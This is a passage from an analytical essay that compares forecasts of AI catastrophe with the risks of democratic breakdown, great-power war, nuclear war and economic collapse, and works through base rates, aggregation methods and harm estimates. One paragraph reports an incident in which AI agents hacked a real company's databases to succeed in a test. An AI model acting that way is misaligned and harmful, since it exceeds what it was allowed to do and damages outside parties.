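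Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. If the sceptics are right, people have more time to learn how to control AI, and a donor could reasonably deal with a nearer danger first. But with an estimate of 30%, the sceptics are clearly concerned too. Karger also thinks the two sides differ more generally about how well the world copes with trouble. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. If Karger is right, these general views may also affect forecasts of democratic breakdown, though the published results do not test this.

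### How the short-range forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* explains that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

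| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every one of these. Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts. The odds would be about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but they are much lower because the same improvements in language models probably explain all four. The experts were also closer on spending. They expected the most expensive AI training run up to 2024 to cost about $65 million, while superforecasters expected $35 million. A 2023 leak put the cost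 of training GPT-4 alone at $63 million.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, and were closer to the truth in the one that did change fast. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change.

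None of this settles who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone who misjudges how soon AI will win a mathematics medal can still be right that people will keep AI under control.

The errors do give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates, because faster progress than they expected makes early AGI more likely. The survey after the tournament suggests that if they were certain of AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 1%, several times their original figure but still well below the experts'. To raise it much further, they would have to change their minds about what happens after AGI arrives.

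### Estimates since the tournament

Other forecasters became more worried soon after the tournament ended. On Metaculus, the estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten. A rise in the same proportion would take the superforecasters' 2.13% to about 5%. But when the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their old answers. The essay points out that nearly everyone in the tournament already expected AGI by 2100, so news that it might come early would not necessarily change their view of the danger. (Its own author, who had put the risk of extinction by AI at 33%, came down to between 20% and 25% after reading the results.)

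Some figures people have quoted in 2026 are much higher. Hubinger, a safety researcher, put the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10%, while the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%. But we can't tell from one person's estimate how far expert opinion as a whole has moved.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can differ greatly from forecasts of catastrophe, though the two are easily confused. The sceptics in the 2023 debate thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100 but a disaster only 0.1% likely. Arrival forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In the survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the forecast dates for AI outperforming people at every task and for AI automating every occupation were 69 years apart, though the two events sound nearly identical.

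The next important test of the tournament's forecasts of AGI's arrival comes in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he has, that would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, though it would still leave open whether AGI leads to catastrophe.

### What the 2026 incidents add

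The Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents hacked outside databases, is most relevant to some tournament participants' claim that AI systems would have no reason to act against people. The agents attacked a real company to succeed in a test, without needing to hate humanity, much as people worried about AI had predicted.

If such an incident is twice as likely when AI is going to cause a catastrophe as when it isn't, observing one would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 2.13% to about 4.2% and the experts' from 12% to about 21%. The true ratio may be lower than two, because many people who doubt that AI will kill hundreds of millions still expect it to misbehave. The gap between the groups would remain either way.

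The incident doesn't show that AI can do what the sceptics in the 2023 debate said would worry them. An agent can break into a database without being able to copy itself, obtain money and computers, and keep running while people try to stop it. OpenAI had also switched off some powerful safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do the same thing with the safeguards on. And killing 800 million people would take far more than the ability to hack a company. The incident might even lower the risk if it leads developers to take more care, a possibility that a calculation like the one above leaves out.

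### Percentages and odds

People give very different answers about small probabilities depending on how a survey asks for them. The institute also surveyed members of the public and found that their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") than when they answered in percentages. A drop of that size would turn an answer of 2%, or 1 in 50, into 1 in 50 million.

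One likely reason is that people usually see percentages in the middle of the range, such as a 40% chance of rain, and see odds used for rare events, such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds, possibly without having thought carefully about either number. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one commenter suspected that examples of very rare events had influenced people more than the odds format did. If so, the problem is less the use of odds than any hint about what a normal answer looks like.

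An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because experts mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times smaller for them and still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. The critic who raised the problem asked whether a median of 2% might have been 1 in 50,000 under another format. Karger said that nobody knows how best to ask for very low probabilities, since most research on forecasting concerns events with a 20% to 80% chance.

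This makes forecasts of AI extinction less reliable than forecasts of democratic breakdown. Even the order of magnitude of the extinction risk is in doubt, whereas people are used to percentages like 8% or 27%, and a political scientist who means 8% is unlikely to write 1 in 12 million.

### Five forecasters and three different answers

A group's estimate also depends on how somebody combines its members' answers. Suppose five forecasters give these invented probabilities of extinction by AI:

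0.01%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 30%.

The mean is their sum divided by five, or 8.7%. The median is the middle answer, 3%.

A third method is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so the five answers become roughly 0.0001, 0.0050, 0.0309, 0.1111 and 0.4286. Multiplying these and taking the fifth root gives combined odds of 0.0149, which convert back to a probability of 0.0149/1.0149, or about 1.5%.

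The same five people can therefore support an estimate of 8.7%, 3% or 1.5%. With eight billion people alive, these mean about 700 million, 240 million and 120 million expected deaths. Each method also reacts differently when one person changes their mind:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3% | 1.5% |
| The highest answer rises from 30% to 60% | 14.7% | 3% | 1.9% |
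| The lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 8.7% | 3% | 0.6% |

The most worried person's estimate accounts for more than two-thirds of the original mean, while the least worried person's estimate has almost no effect on it. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to the least worried person's estimate. Neither change affects the median.

The right choice depends on why the estimates differ. If a donor thinks that one of the five has the correct probability but has no idea which, the mean is right, because it averages the expected harm over the five possibilities. If all five are roughly estimating the same number and tend to be wrong by some multiple, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. The median is a safe choice when some answers may be careless. If 95 people say 0.1% and five say 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 2.6%, but the median is 0.1%.

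The institute reports medians. On the short-range questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good argument for using medians to predict test scores. The argument is weaker for estimating expected harm, because a small chance that the most worried people are right may account for most of that harm.

When forecasters' answers are moderate and fairly close together, the method of combining them hardly matters. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a major natural pandemic over ten years. Its six members answered 30%, 25%, 24%, 28%, 10% and 21.6%. The group used the geometric mean of these probabilities, which is 22%. The ordinary mean is 23% and the median is 24.5%.

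Published forecasts of the two risks don't all report the same kind of average. The political scientists' 8% for 2032 is a mean, while the tournament's 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is a median. A few very high answers can raise a mean a lot, and no answer can be below zero, so the tournament's means for AI are probably well above its medians. The political scientists' median would likewise be below 8% if a few of them gave very high answers. Comparing the published figures directly therefore probably makes an AI catastrophe look less likely, relative to democratic breakdown, than comparing means would.

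## War and economic collapse as points of comparison

Unlike AI catastrophe, war and economic collapse have long historical records. Scholars have counted wars between the leading powers over five centuries, and economists have output figures for dozens of countries going back to 1870. These records give reasonable estimates of how often such events happen. They are much less useful for judging how bad the worst case could be, because it has never happened. In war, the worst case could account for most of the expected deaths.

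### How often great powers fight

Over the past 500 years, about two major wars between great powers have broken out per century. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare, uses this rate to calculate a yearly risk of 2%. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one such war by 2100 would be about 80%. Clare also draws on forecasts and the current state of international relations, and estimates a chance of about 30% before 2050.

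Clare's 30% forecast covers any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. He thinks a third world war is much less likely. But the historical rate comes from a count of far larger wars. One of its main sources, the political scientist Jack Levy, included only wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers and killed more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. The Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, would meet Clare's definition but not Levy's. The historical rate therefore fits Clare's forecast less well than it seems to, and wars that meet his definition should be more common than two per century.

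Historians also disagree about the count. Seven studies that Levy compared found an average of 1.5 such wars per century, which would lower the chance of one by 2100 from about 80% to 69%.

### Whether the long peace is a trend or luck

The great powers have avoided a war of Levy's kind since 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this peace reflects a real decline in violence. People who agree with him usually point to nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy. Democracies have almost never fought each other, so widespread democratic breakdown could make war more likely. But democracy can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war, since the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy.

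Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, argued in *Only the Dead* that the data show no such decline. He compared the number of clashes in which both sides used force with the number of pairs of countries that were close or powerful enough to fight. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since the early 19th century except the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to roughly its level in the late 1800s. Aaron Clauset, and separately Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, also found that the peace since 1945 is compatible with the long-run pattern of war.

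Braumoeller's data have a serious gap in their early years. The dataset includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, because it covers only states with diplomats in both Britain and France. A broader dataset includes 135. The early figures therefore describe Europe during an unusually calm period, just after the Napoleonic Wars, while the later ones describe the whole world. Better coverage of the early years might well reveal a decline in war.

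If the risk of a major war were 2% a year, the chance of 77 years without one would be 21%, so luck could explain their absence. Clare calculated how much those years should change a person's estimate of the risk. He began with 65% confidence that the risk had stayed constant and 35% that it had fallen, and assumed that a fall meant a risk 80% lower, or 0.4% a year. At that lower rate, the chance of 77 years without a major war would be 73%, about 3.5 times as high as under a constant risk. Updating on those years gives 35% confidence in a constant risk and 65% in a lower one. Weighting the two rates accordingly gives a 45% chance of a major war by 2100. Five forecasters from Samotsvety, who reviewed Clare's work, put the chance at 23.5%.

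On the same assumptions, the peace would have to last about 220 years, until the 2160s, before anyone could be 95% confident that the risk had fallen. People deciding what to fund now will therefore not be able to use the record of wars to establish whether the risk has changed, even though that record covers five centuries.

### Why the rarest wars matter most

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. 80,000 Hours reports that in a standard dataset of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war had 8,000 battle deaths, while the mean was 334,000. The Second World War greatly raises the mean, with almost 17 million battle deaths, more than half the total for all 95 wars. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

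A simple power law shows what follows from this. Suppose that every war kills at least 1,000 people, and that the chance of a war killing at least *x* people is

*P*(*x*) = (1,000/*x*)^0.5.

A war that kills at least 100,000 people then has a 10% chance, and one that kills at least 10 million has a 1% chance. Each time the death toll rises a hundredfold, the probability falls only tenfold, so the larger wars contribute more to the average:

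| Deaths in the war | Share of wars | Contribution to the average death toll per war |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 68% | 2,200 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 22% | 6,800 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 7% | 21,600 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2% | 68,400 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 0.7% | 216,200 |
| Over 100 million | 0.3% | 5,340,000 |

The last row caps the deaths from any one war at eight billion, the number of people alive. Without a cap, this power law has no finite average. If wars never killed more than 100 million people, the average would be about 315,000 deaths, and the largest 0.7% of wars would cause more than two-thirds of all deaths. With the cap at eight billion, the average rises to 5.7 million, and 94% of it comes from wars larger than any in the dataset.

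The exponent of 0.5 is a simplification, but it comes close to Braumoeller's own estimates. He estimates that a war has about a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 10 million battle deaths and at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. With 50 wars in the next century, the chance of extinction would be about 1.5%.

Clare thinks this estimate is too high. An extinction-level war would have to be more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. A power law also treats a border clash between Belize and Guatemala as if it could escalate as far as one between China and India. In other fields, the largest events are often rarer than a power law implies. For instance, when the researcher David Roodman used a more flexible curve for solar storms, the estimated risk of an extreme one fell about a hundredfold. But the model uses battle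 deaths, which exclude civilians, and most of the wars in the data came before nuclear weapons, so it could also underestimate the risk. Clare puts the risk of an extinction-level war this century at 0.025% to 1%, and the Samotsvety forecasters gave 0.1%.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

There is much less data on nuclear war, because only one war has involved nuclear weapons. Some participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament set the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, since the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others started from one or two hostile uses in 77 years. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes a team that found the choice of base rate could change the forecast tenfold or more.

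The institute later ran the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

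Participants also said how particular events would change their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China will invade Taiwan by 2030, and would roughly double their forecast if it did. A war between Russia and the United States would triple the forecast, but the experts thought such a war only 5% likely by 2030. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion, because they thought it might frighten governments into taking more care.

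The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 1.83% chance that superforecasters in the tournament gave to nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050. That would be at least 80 times as many deaths as in the event given 1%, so it should be less likely. The five extra years explain only a small part of the difference. The two forecasts may have come from different people, but the mismatch shows that even skilled forecasters' answers on such questions can easily be off by a factor of two or more.

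Earlier surveys show that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was accurate. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but that was also the most likely result if 20% was right.

Experts disagree more when they have to imagine a crisis step by step. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) gave 36 experts invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and asked how likely the fighting was to pass a series of thresholds, from 100 further deaths up to a nuclear strike on an American state. In one scenario involving China, estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war ranged from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in a billion trillion, a difference of twenty orders of magnitude.

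Much of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. An expert who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while one who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. Estimates of AI catastrophe that multiply several uncertain steps have the same problem. The experts were also surprisingly sure how escalation would happen. On average, they gave the route they thought most likely a 70% to 75% chance of being the one that led to all-out war, but in every scenario they disagreed about which route that was, with at least five different routes chosen across the group.

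Such estimates still affect what governments do. In early 2025, Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said that fear of nuclear use partly explained the reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that even a rise in the probability of nuclear use from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious.

The more recent forecasts have changed little. On Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, the probability rose from 20% in March 2023 to 22% in September 2026. To count, a war must cause more than 10 million deaths and involve countries with over 30% of the world's output or half its people. On another Metaculus question that runs to 2050, tetraspace's *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (2020), the probability fell from 31% in March 2023 to 25% in November 2025. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), the Managing the Atom Project's announcement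 of a talk at Harvard, again gives 5% and 1% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, but these figures appear to come from the 2024 survey and so add no new evidence.

Metaculus' 22% and Clare's 30% are for very different wars. Combining them would imply that most wars between great powers kill more than 10 million people, whereas Clare expects the next one to cause fewer than a million casualties.

### Economic collapse

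In 2008, the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa looked for every fall of 10% or more in output or consumption per person since 1870, in countries with good enough records. They found that a country had about a 3.5% chance a year of entering such a collapse, which implies about a 30% chance over ten years. The average fall was 21% to 22% and took about three and a half years to reach the bottom. In a 2006 paper, Barro had counted only falls of at least 15% and found a risk of about 1.7% a year. The frequency of disasters therefore depends heavily on the threshold used to define them, as it does with democratic breakdown.

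Many of the worst cases occurred during the two world wars and the Great Depression, so there are fewer independent cases than the total count. The record also mixes poor countries with rich ones, and wartime destruction with financial crises, so 3.5% is a doubtful estimate for a rich country at peace.

None of these collapses came close to ending civilization. Germany and Japan each lost around half of their output or more at the end of the Second World War, but by 1960 both were richer than before the war. Other countries still had working industries and could send help. That might not be true after a collapse that hit every country at once, and Barro's record includes no such case.

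Economic collapse sometimes comes before the end of a democracy. German democracy survived the hyperinflation of 1923 but not the Depression, when mass unemployment helped the Nazis become the largest party. The United States had an even deeper slump in the same years and remained a democracy. Greece lost about a quarter of its output after 2008, but its voters could still remove their governments. The American backsliding of 2025 happened without an economic collapse. A collapse probably raises the risk of breakdown, especially in a poor or young democracy, but it does not predict breakdown well by itself.

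### How governments rank unlike risks

Governments have to plan for wars, floods, pandemics and cyberattacks, and many compare them on a grid of likelihood and impact. The 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for each emergency and rates its likelihood and impact on five-level scales. This lets officials compare dangers without agreeing on an exact probability for each.

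The highest level of impact begins at about 1,000 deaths, so human extinction could rank no higher than an emergency that killed a few thousand people. In the 2023 edition, the pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, had the same impact level as emergencies hundreds of times smaller.

A hypothetical risk with a 10% chance of causing 2,000 deaths would look far worse in the register than one with a 0.1% chance of causing 800,000. Both would have the highest impact rating, and the first would be three levels higher for likelihood. But the second has more expected deaths, 800 compared with 200. A single worst case also doesn't show how much more harm an even rarer event might do, which matters most for risks with heavy tails. And because the register covers no more than about the next five years, it is poorly suited to dangers that grow over decades.

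The 2023 edition did not place AI on the grid and classed it as a chronic risk, meaning a lasting problem that can make emergencies more likely or more severe. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. The register has no entry for the breakdown of British democracy. One likely reason is that the register covers emergencies the government would respond to, and governments often cause democratic breakdowns themselves.

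A 2022 US law required an assessment of threats to global civilization. The research organisation RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024, covering asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. RAND treated AI largely as something that could worsen other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Democratic breakdown is not one of the six, and the loss of democracy in one country would not normally count as a threat to global civilization under the law.

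A donor therefore cannot use either document to decide whether AI or democratic breakdown deserves more money. But breakdown could join war and economic collapse on such a grid fairly easily, because it too has a base rate, and data are lacking only for the most extreme case. AI catastrophe has no base rate. If an estimate of ordinary democratic breakdown were a hundred times too high, comparing it with past cases would soon reveal the error, but an estimate of AI catastrophe could be just as wrong without contradicting the historical record.

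## How bad each outcome would be, and how long it would last

Most democratic breakdowns kill few people, though a handful have led to millions of deaths. About half of the breakdowns in the past 30 years were soon reversed. The expected harm of a breakdown therefore depends heavily on the small chances that the new regime will be extremely violent or never end. An AI catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would cause about ten times as many deaths as the Second World War, and one that caused human extinction would be permanent.

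### From Hungary to Cambodia

Viktor Orbán held power in Hungary for sixteen years, until voters removed him in April 2026. He did not kill his opponents or jail them in large numbers. WSOC-TV's *Following an election earthquake, Hungary ponders life after Orbán* describes how he used a two-thirds majority in parliament to pass a new constitution, rewrite the electoral system and reshape the judiciary. He also cracked down on the press and discriminated against gay and transgender people. The Indian Express' *What’s next for Péter Magyar* cites an investigation that found companies controlled by 13 of Orbán's closest allies received €28 billion in government contracts between 2010 and 2025.

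Turkey's course was harsher. After a failed coup killed about 250 people in 2016, the government purged the civil service. By 2024, courts had convicted more than 125,000 people of links to the movement the government blamed for the coup. In 2025, the authorities jailed the mayor of Istanbul, the president's strongest rival.

Chile's military overthrew an elected government in 1973 and ruled until 1990. Official commissions later identified about 3,200 people the regime had killed or made to disappear, and about 38,000 who survived political imprisonment and torture. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities, abolished money and forced most people to work in the fields. Between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's nearly 8 million people died in less than four years.

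The table shows what the same rates would mean in a country of 343 million people, the size of the United States.

| Course | Length | Deaths | Political prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 16 years | Almost none | Almost none |
| Turkey | Continuing | Hard to separate from the Kurdish conflict | 540,000 |
| Chile | 17 years | 110,000 | 1.3 million |
| Cambodia | Under 4 years | 75 million | Most of the population, in forced labour |

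Germany is a better example of democratic breakdown than Cambodia, which wasn't a democracy when the Khmer Rouge won a civil war there. The Nazis came to power in 1933 after winning more seats than any other party, then murdered about six million Jews and started a war that killed tens of millions of people.

Such cases are a poor guide to the average. Suppose a breakdown in a country of this size has a 90% chance of following the Hungarian course, a 9.9% chance of following the Chilean one and a 0.1% chance of following the Cambodian one. These invented chances give an average of

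0.099 × 110,000 + 0.001 × 75 million ≈ 86,000 deaths.

Treating the Cambodian toll as typical would overstate expected deaths by a factor of almost 900, while omitting that case would reduce the average to about 11,000, an eighth of the correct figure. As with war, the rarest case affects the average most, and its probability is the hardest to estimate.

Today's autocrats may be less likely than earlier ones to kill on a large scale. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that 20th-century dictatorships mostly ruled through fear, whereas many newer autocrats stay popular by controlling what people learn about them. Such rulers harass critics but have little need to murder them. However, Nord and colleagues found that torture was getting substantially worse in 33 countries in 2025, so any shift away from violence may not last.

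### Income, health, famine and mass killing

In 2019, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors published the best-known study of democracy and income. They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years. Countries often democratize during a slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the benefit. To avoid this, the researchers compared countries whose incomes had been moving in similar ways.

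If a breakdown has the opposite effect, income would end up about 17% lower than it would have been (1 − 1/1.2), though the loss would take decades to appear in full. However, a 2008 review of 84 studies by Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu found no direct effect of democracy on growth, although it found indirect benefits, for example through education. Few very rich countries have lost their democracies, so there is little direct evidence for applying the 17% figure to the United States.

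The evidence on health has a similar limitation. In a 2019 *Lancet* study of 170 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that in countries that became democracies, life expectancy at age 15, excluding HIV deaths, was on average 3% higher after ten years. For someone who would otherwise live another 60 years, that is nearly two extra years. Democratic experience was linked to fewer deaths from heart disease, tuberculosis and road accidents, which governments can reduce through better hospitals and safety rules. The researchers used several statistical methods to isolate the effect of democracy, but nobody can assign countries to regimes at random. A breakdown might also do less damage than a democratic transition does good, because hospitals and trained doctors remain after a change of regime.

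The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report the hunger and voters punish the government. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people while officials hid the failed harvest. India had no famine on that scale after independence. But Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out that more people died in India every eight years because of its higher ordinary death rate than had died in China's famine. Elections gave Indian governments a strong reason to stop a sudden disaster, but a much weaker one to reduce everyday malnutrition.

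The political scientist Barbara Harff examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. She found that autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit such killings in these crises. That estimate applies to countries already in a violent crisis, so it is weak evidence about the risk in a peaceful autocracy like Orbán's Hungary.

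### Deaths from the cuts to American aid

A change of government in a powerful country can also kill people abroad. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and then closed the agency. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the cuts would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 million to 19.7 million). They compared death rates in 133 countries that had received different amounts of aid, then projected the result forward.

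Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used a different method, multiplying spending on particular programmes by the estimated number of lives each dollar saves. They estimated that all American aid had been saving about 3.3 million lives a year. When they later looked at how far spending had actually fallen, they estimated the deaths for 2025 at between 500,000 and 1 million. The *Lancet* figure averages more than 2 million a year.

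The lower estimate is more believable for the first year, because some HIV and malaria programmes continued and recipient countries replaced part of the money. A comparison of whole countries can also overstate USAID's effect by including improvements that had other causes. But both figures come from models, and it may take years of household surveys to show how many people died.

Deaths caused by the end of USAID are not in themselves a cost of democratic breakdown, though one commenter on Lintz's post saw the agency's end as a reason to think autocracy under Trump would be much worse than they had assumed. Voters chose Trump in a free election, and an elected president could have cut aid just as deeply in a healthy democracy. The administration said that much of the money had been wasted, and voters are entitled to choose a government that spends less abroad. If every harmful policy counted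 as a cost of breakdown, an estimate of that cost would only measure how much its author disliked the government.

The harm from democratic breakdown is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. The commenter's reason is consistent with this, since they doubted that an autocratic government would ever restore the aid. Suppose the loss of aid causes 700,000 deaths a year, and the chance that a later government would restore it is 40% if democracy survives and 10% if it doesn't. Breakdown would then be responsible for (0.4 − 0.1) × 700,000 = 210,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of the total.

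Democratic backsliding might also have caused part of the harm. Critics argue that a president cannot legally close an agency that Congress created and funded. If they are right, and a stronger Congress would have kept the programmes running, weaker checks on the president contributed to the deaths even though elections remained free.

### Deaths, healthy years and money

A count of deaths is the easiest scale to understand, but it gives a child's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's and leaves out everyone a regime jails, tortures or drives abroad. Health researchers often count healthy years lost instead. They add the years lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, with each year in poor health multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). In the Global Burden of Disease study, blindness has a weight of about 0.19 and severe depression about 0.66.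 There is no weight for living without political freedom, so anyone who wants to include it must choose one.

To compare deaths with lost income, analysts convert deaths into money by multiplying them by the value of a statistical life, as Shulman and Thornley did. That value depends on income, because richer people will pay more to reduce their own risk of dying. If it rises in proportion to income, one American death counts for as much as about 30 Cambodian deaths. The method also doesn't work for very large losses. At $10 million each, eight billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion, about 700 years of the world's output, which nobody could pay.

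The next table converts the harm of the Chilean course, in a country the size of the United States, between healthy years and dollars. This assumes that each death means the loss of 40 healthy years, that imprisonment and its after-effects take two from each prisoner, and that a year without political freedom is as bad as losing 1% of a healthy year. At $10 million per death, each healthy year is worth $250,000.

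| Loss | Amount | Healthy years lost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 110,000 | 4.4 million | $1.1 trillion |
| Political imprisonment | 1.3 million people | 2.6 million | $0.7 trillion |
| Political freedom | 343 million people for 17 years | 58 million | $14.6 trillion |
| Total | | 65 million | $16.3 trillion |

Even at a weight of 1%, lost freedom makes up almost nine-tenths of the harm, because it affects everybody every year. The total would rise to about 590 million healthy years at a weight of 10% and fall to 7 million at a weight of zero. The choice of weight can change the total more than eightyfold, and no experiment can show which weight is right.

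The table omits lost income. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so a 17% loss would come to about $5 trillion a year once it reached its full size. Measured in money, one year of that loss would be several times as large as the harm from all the killings over 17 years. Readers who find that absurd have good reason to report deaths separately from money.

The table also assumes that the yearly loss of freedom is constant, so a regime that lasts twice as long does twice the harm. That is reasonable for freedom, but killing can be concentrated in a short period, as in Chile, where the regime killed more than half of its victims in the first few months. A long autocracy can therefore kill fewer people than a short one while causing a greater total loss of freedom.

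### How often countries recover

V-Dem calls any substantial loss of democracy "autocratization", including when it happens in a country that is already an autocracy. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, set out the rules for deciding when one episode ends and another begins:

- An episode starts when a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index falls by at least 0.01 in a year. It counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10.
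- It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when it barely moves for five years.
- If a substantial rise begins within five years of the end, the fall and the rise together count as a "turnaround", which later V-Dem work calls a U-turn.

An episode need not involve the breakdown of a democracy. V-Dem's episodes include moves towards democracy as well as away from it, and only about 32% of them turn a democracy into an autocracy or the reverse (Our World in Data, 2026).

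Under these rules, 32 (70%) of the 46 episodes that had finished since the mid-1990s turned around. A later version of the research raised this to 73%, the figure behind Lintz's correction. The 70% leaves out 40 episodes that were still going on at the end of 2022. If none of those turned around, the share would be 37%, and if all of them did, it would be 84%. Ten of the 32 turnarounds took place in countries that were already electoral autocracies when the episode started.

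V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief is more useful here because it covers only episodes that began in democracies. Of the 49 such episodes that had finished since 1994, 41 led to breakdown. Democracy returned in a U-turn after 54% of those breakdowns, or about 22 of the 41. Together with the eight episodes that avoided breakdown, about 30 of the 49 ended in democracy and about 19, or 39%, did not. That is somewhat worse than the 30% in Lintz's correction. His original figure of 70% may have been a garbled version of a real finding, because 84% of these democracies became autocracies, at least for a while.

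These percentages apply only to countries where democracy has already declined substantially. More than half of all democracies had no such decline between 1994 and 2023. The United States now meets V-Dem's definition of one, but the 49 finished cases include many poorer countries with younger institutions, so its chance of breakdown is probably below 84%.

In countries that recovered, the decline stopped within four to six years on average, about one electoral cycle. V-Dem found that no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, had regained its earlier level after a decline lasting more than a decade, and concluded that reversal after ten years is "close to impossible".

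That conclusion is too strong if it means that democracy never returns. Chile successfully returned to democracy after nearly 17 years, but V-Dem doesn't count this as a U-turn because it treats the dictatorship as a separate, durable regime. The same rule excludes Argentina's return to democracy in 1983, because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery, and the limit is five. The U-turn figures therefore measure how many countries recover quickly, and the share that recover eventually must be higher.

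### Whether recoveries last

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that V-Dem's figures are dangerously optimistic. It examines countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and counts a recovery as lasting only if the country kept its level of democracy for at least five years. Before 1994, about 82% of recoveries lasted. Since then, only two of about 20 have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries ceased to be democracies in the sixth year. Of the 68 U-turns (declines in democracy followed by recoveries) between 1900 and 2022, 36 began and ended in autocracy, so they are weak evidence that democracies are resilient.

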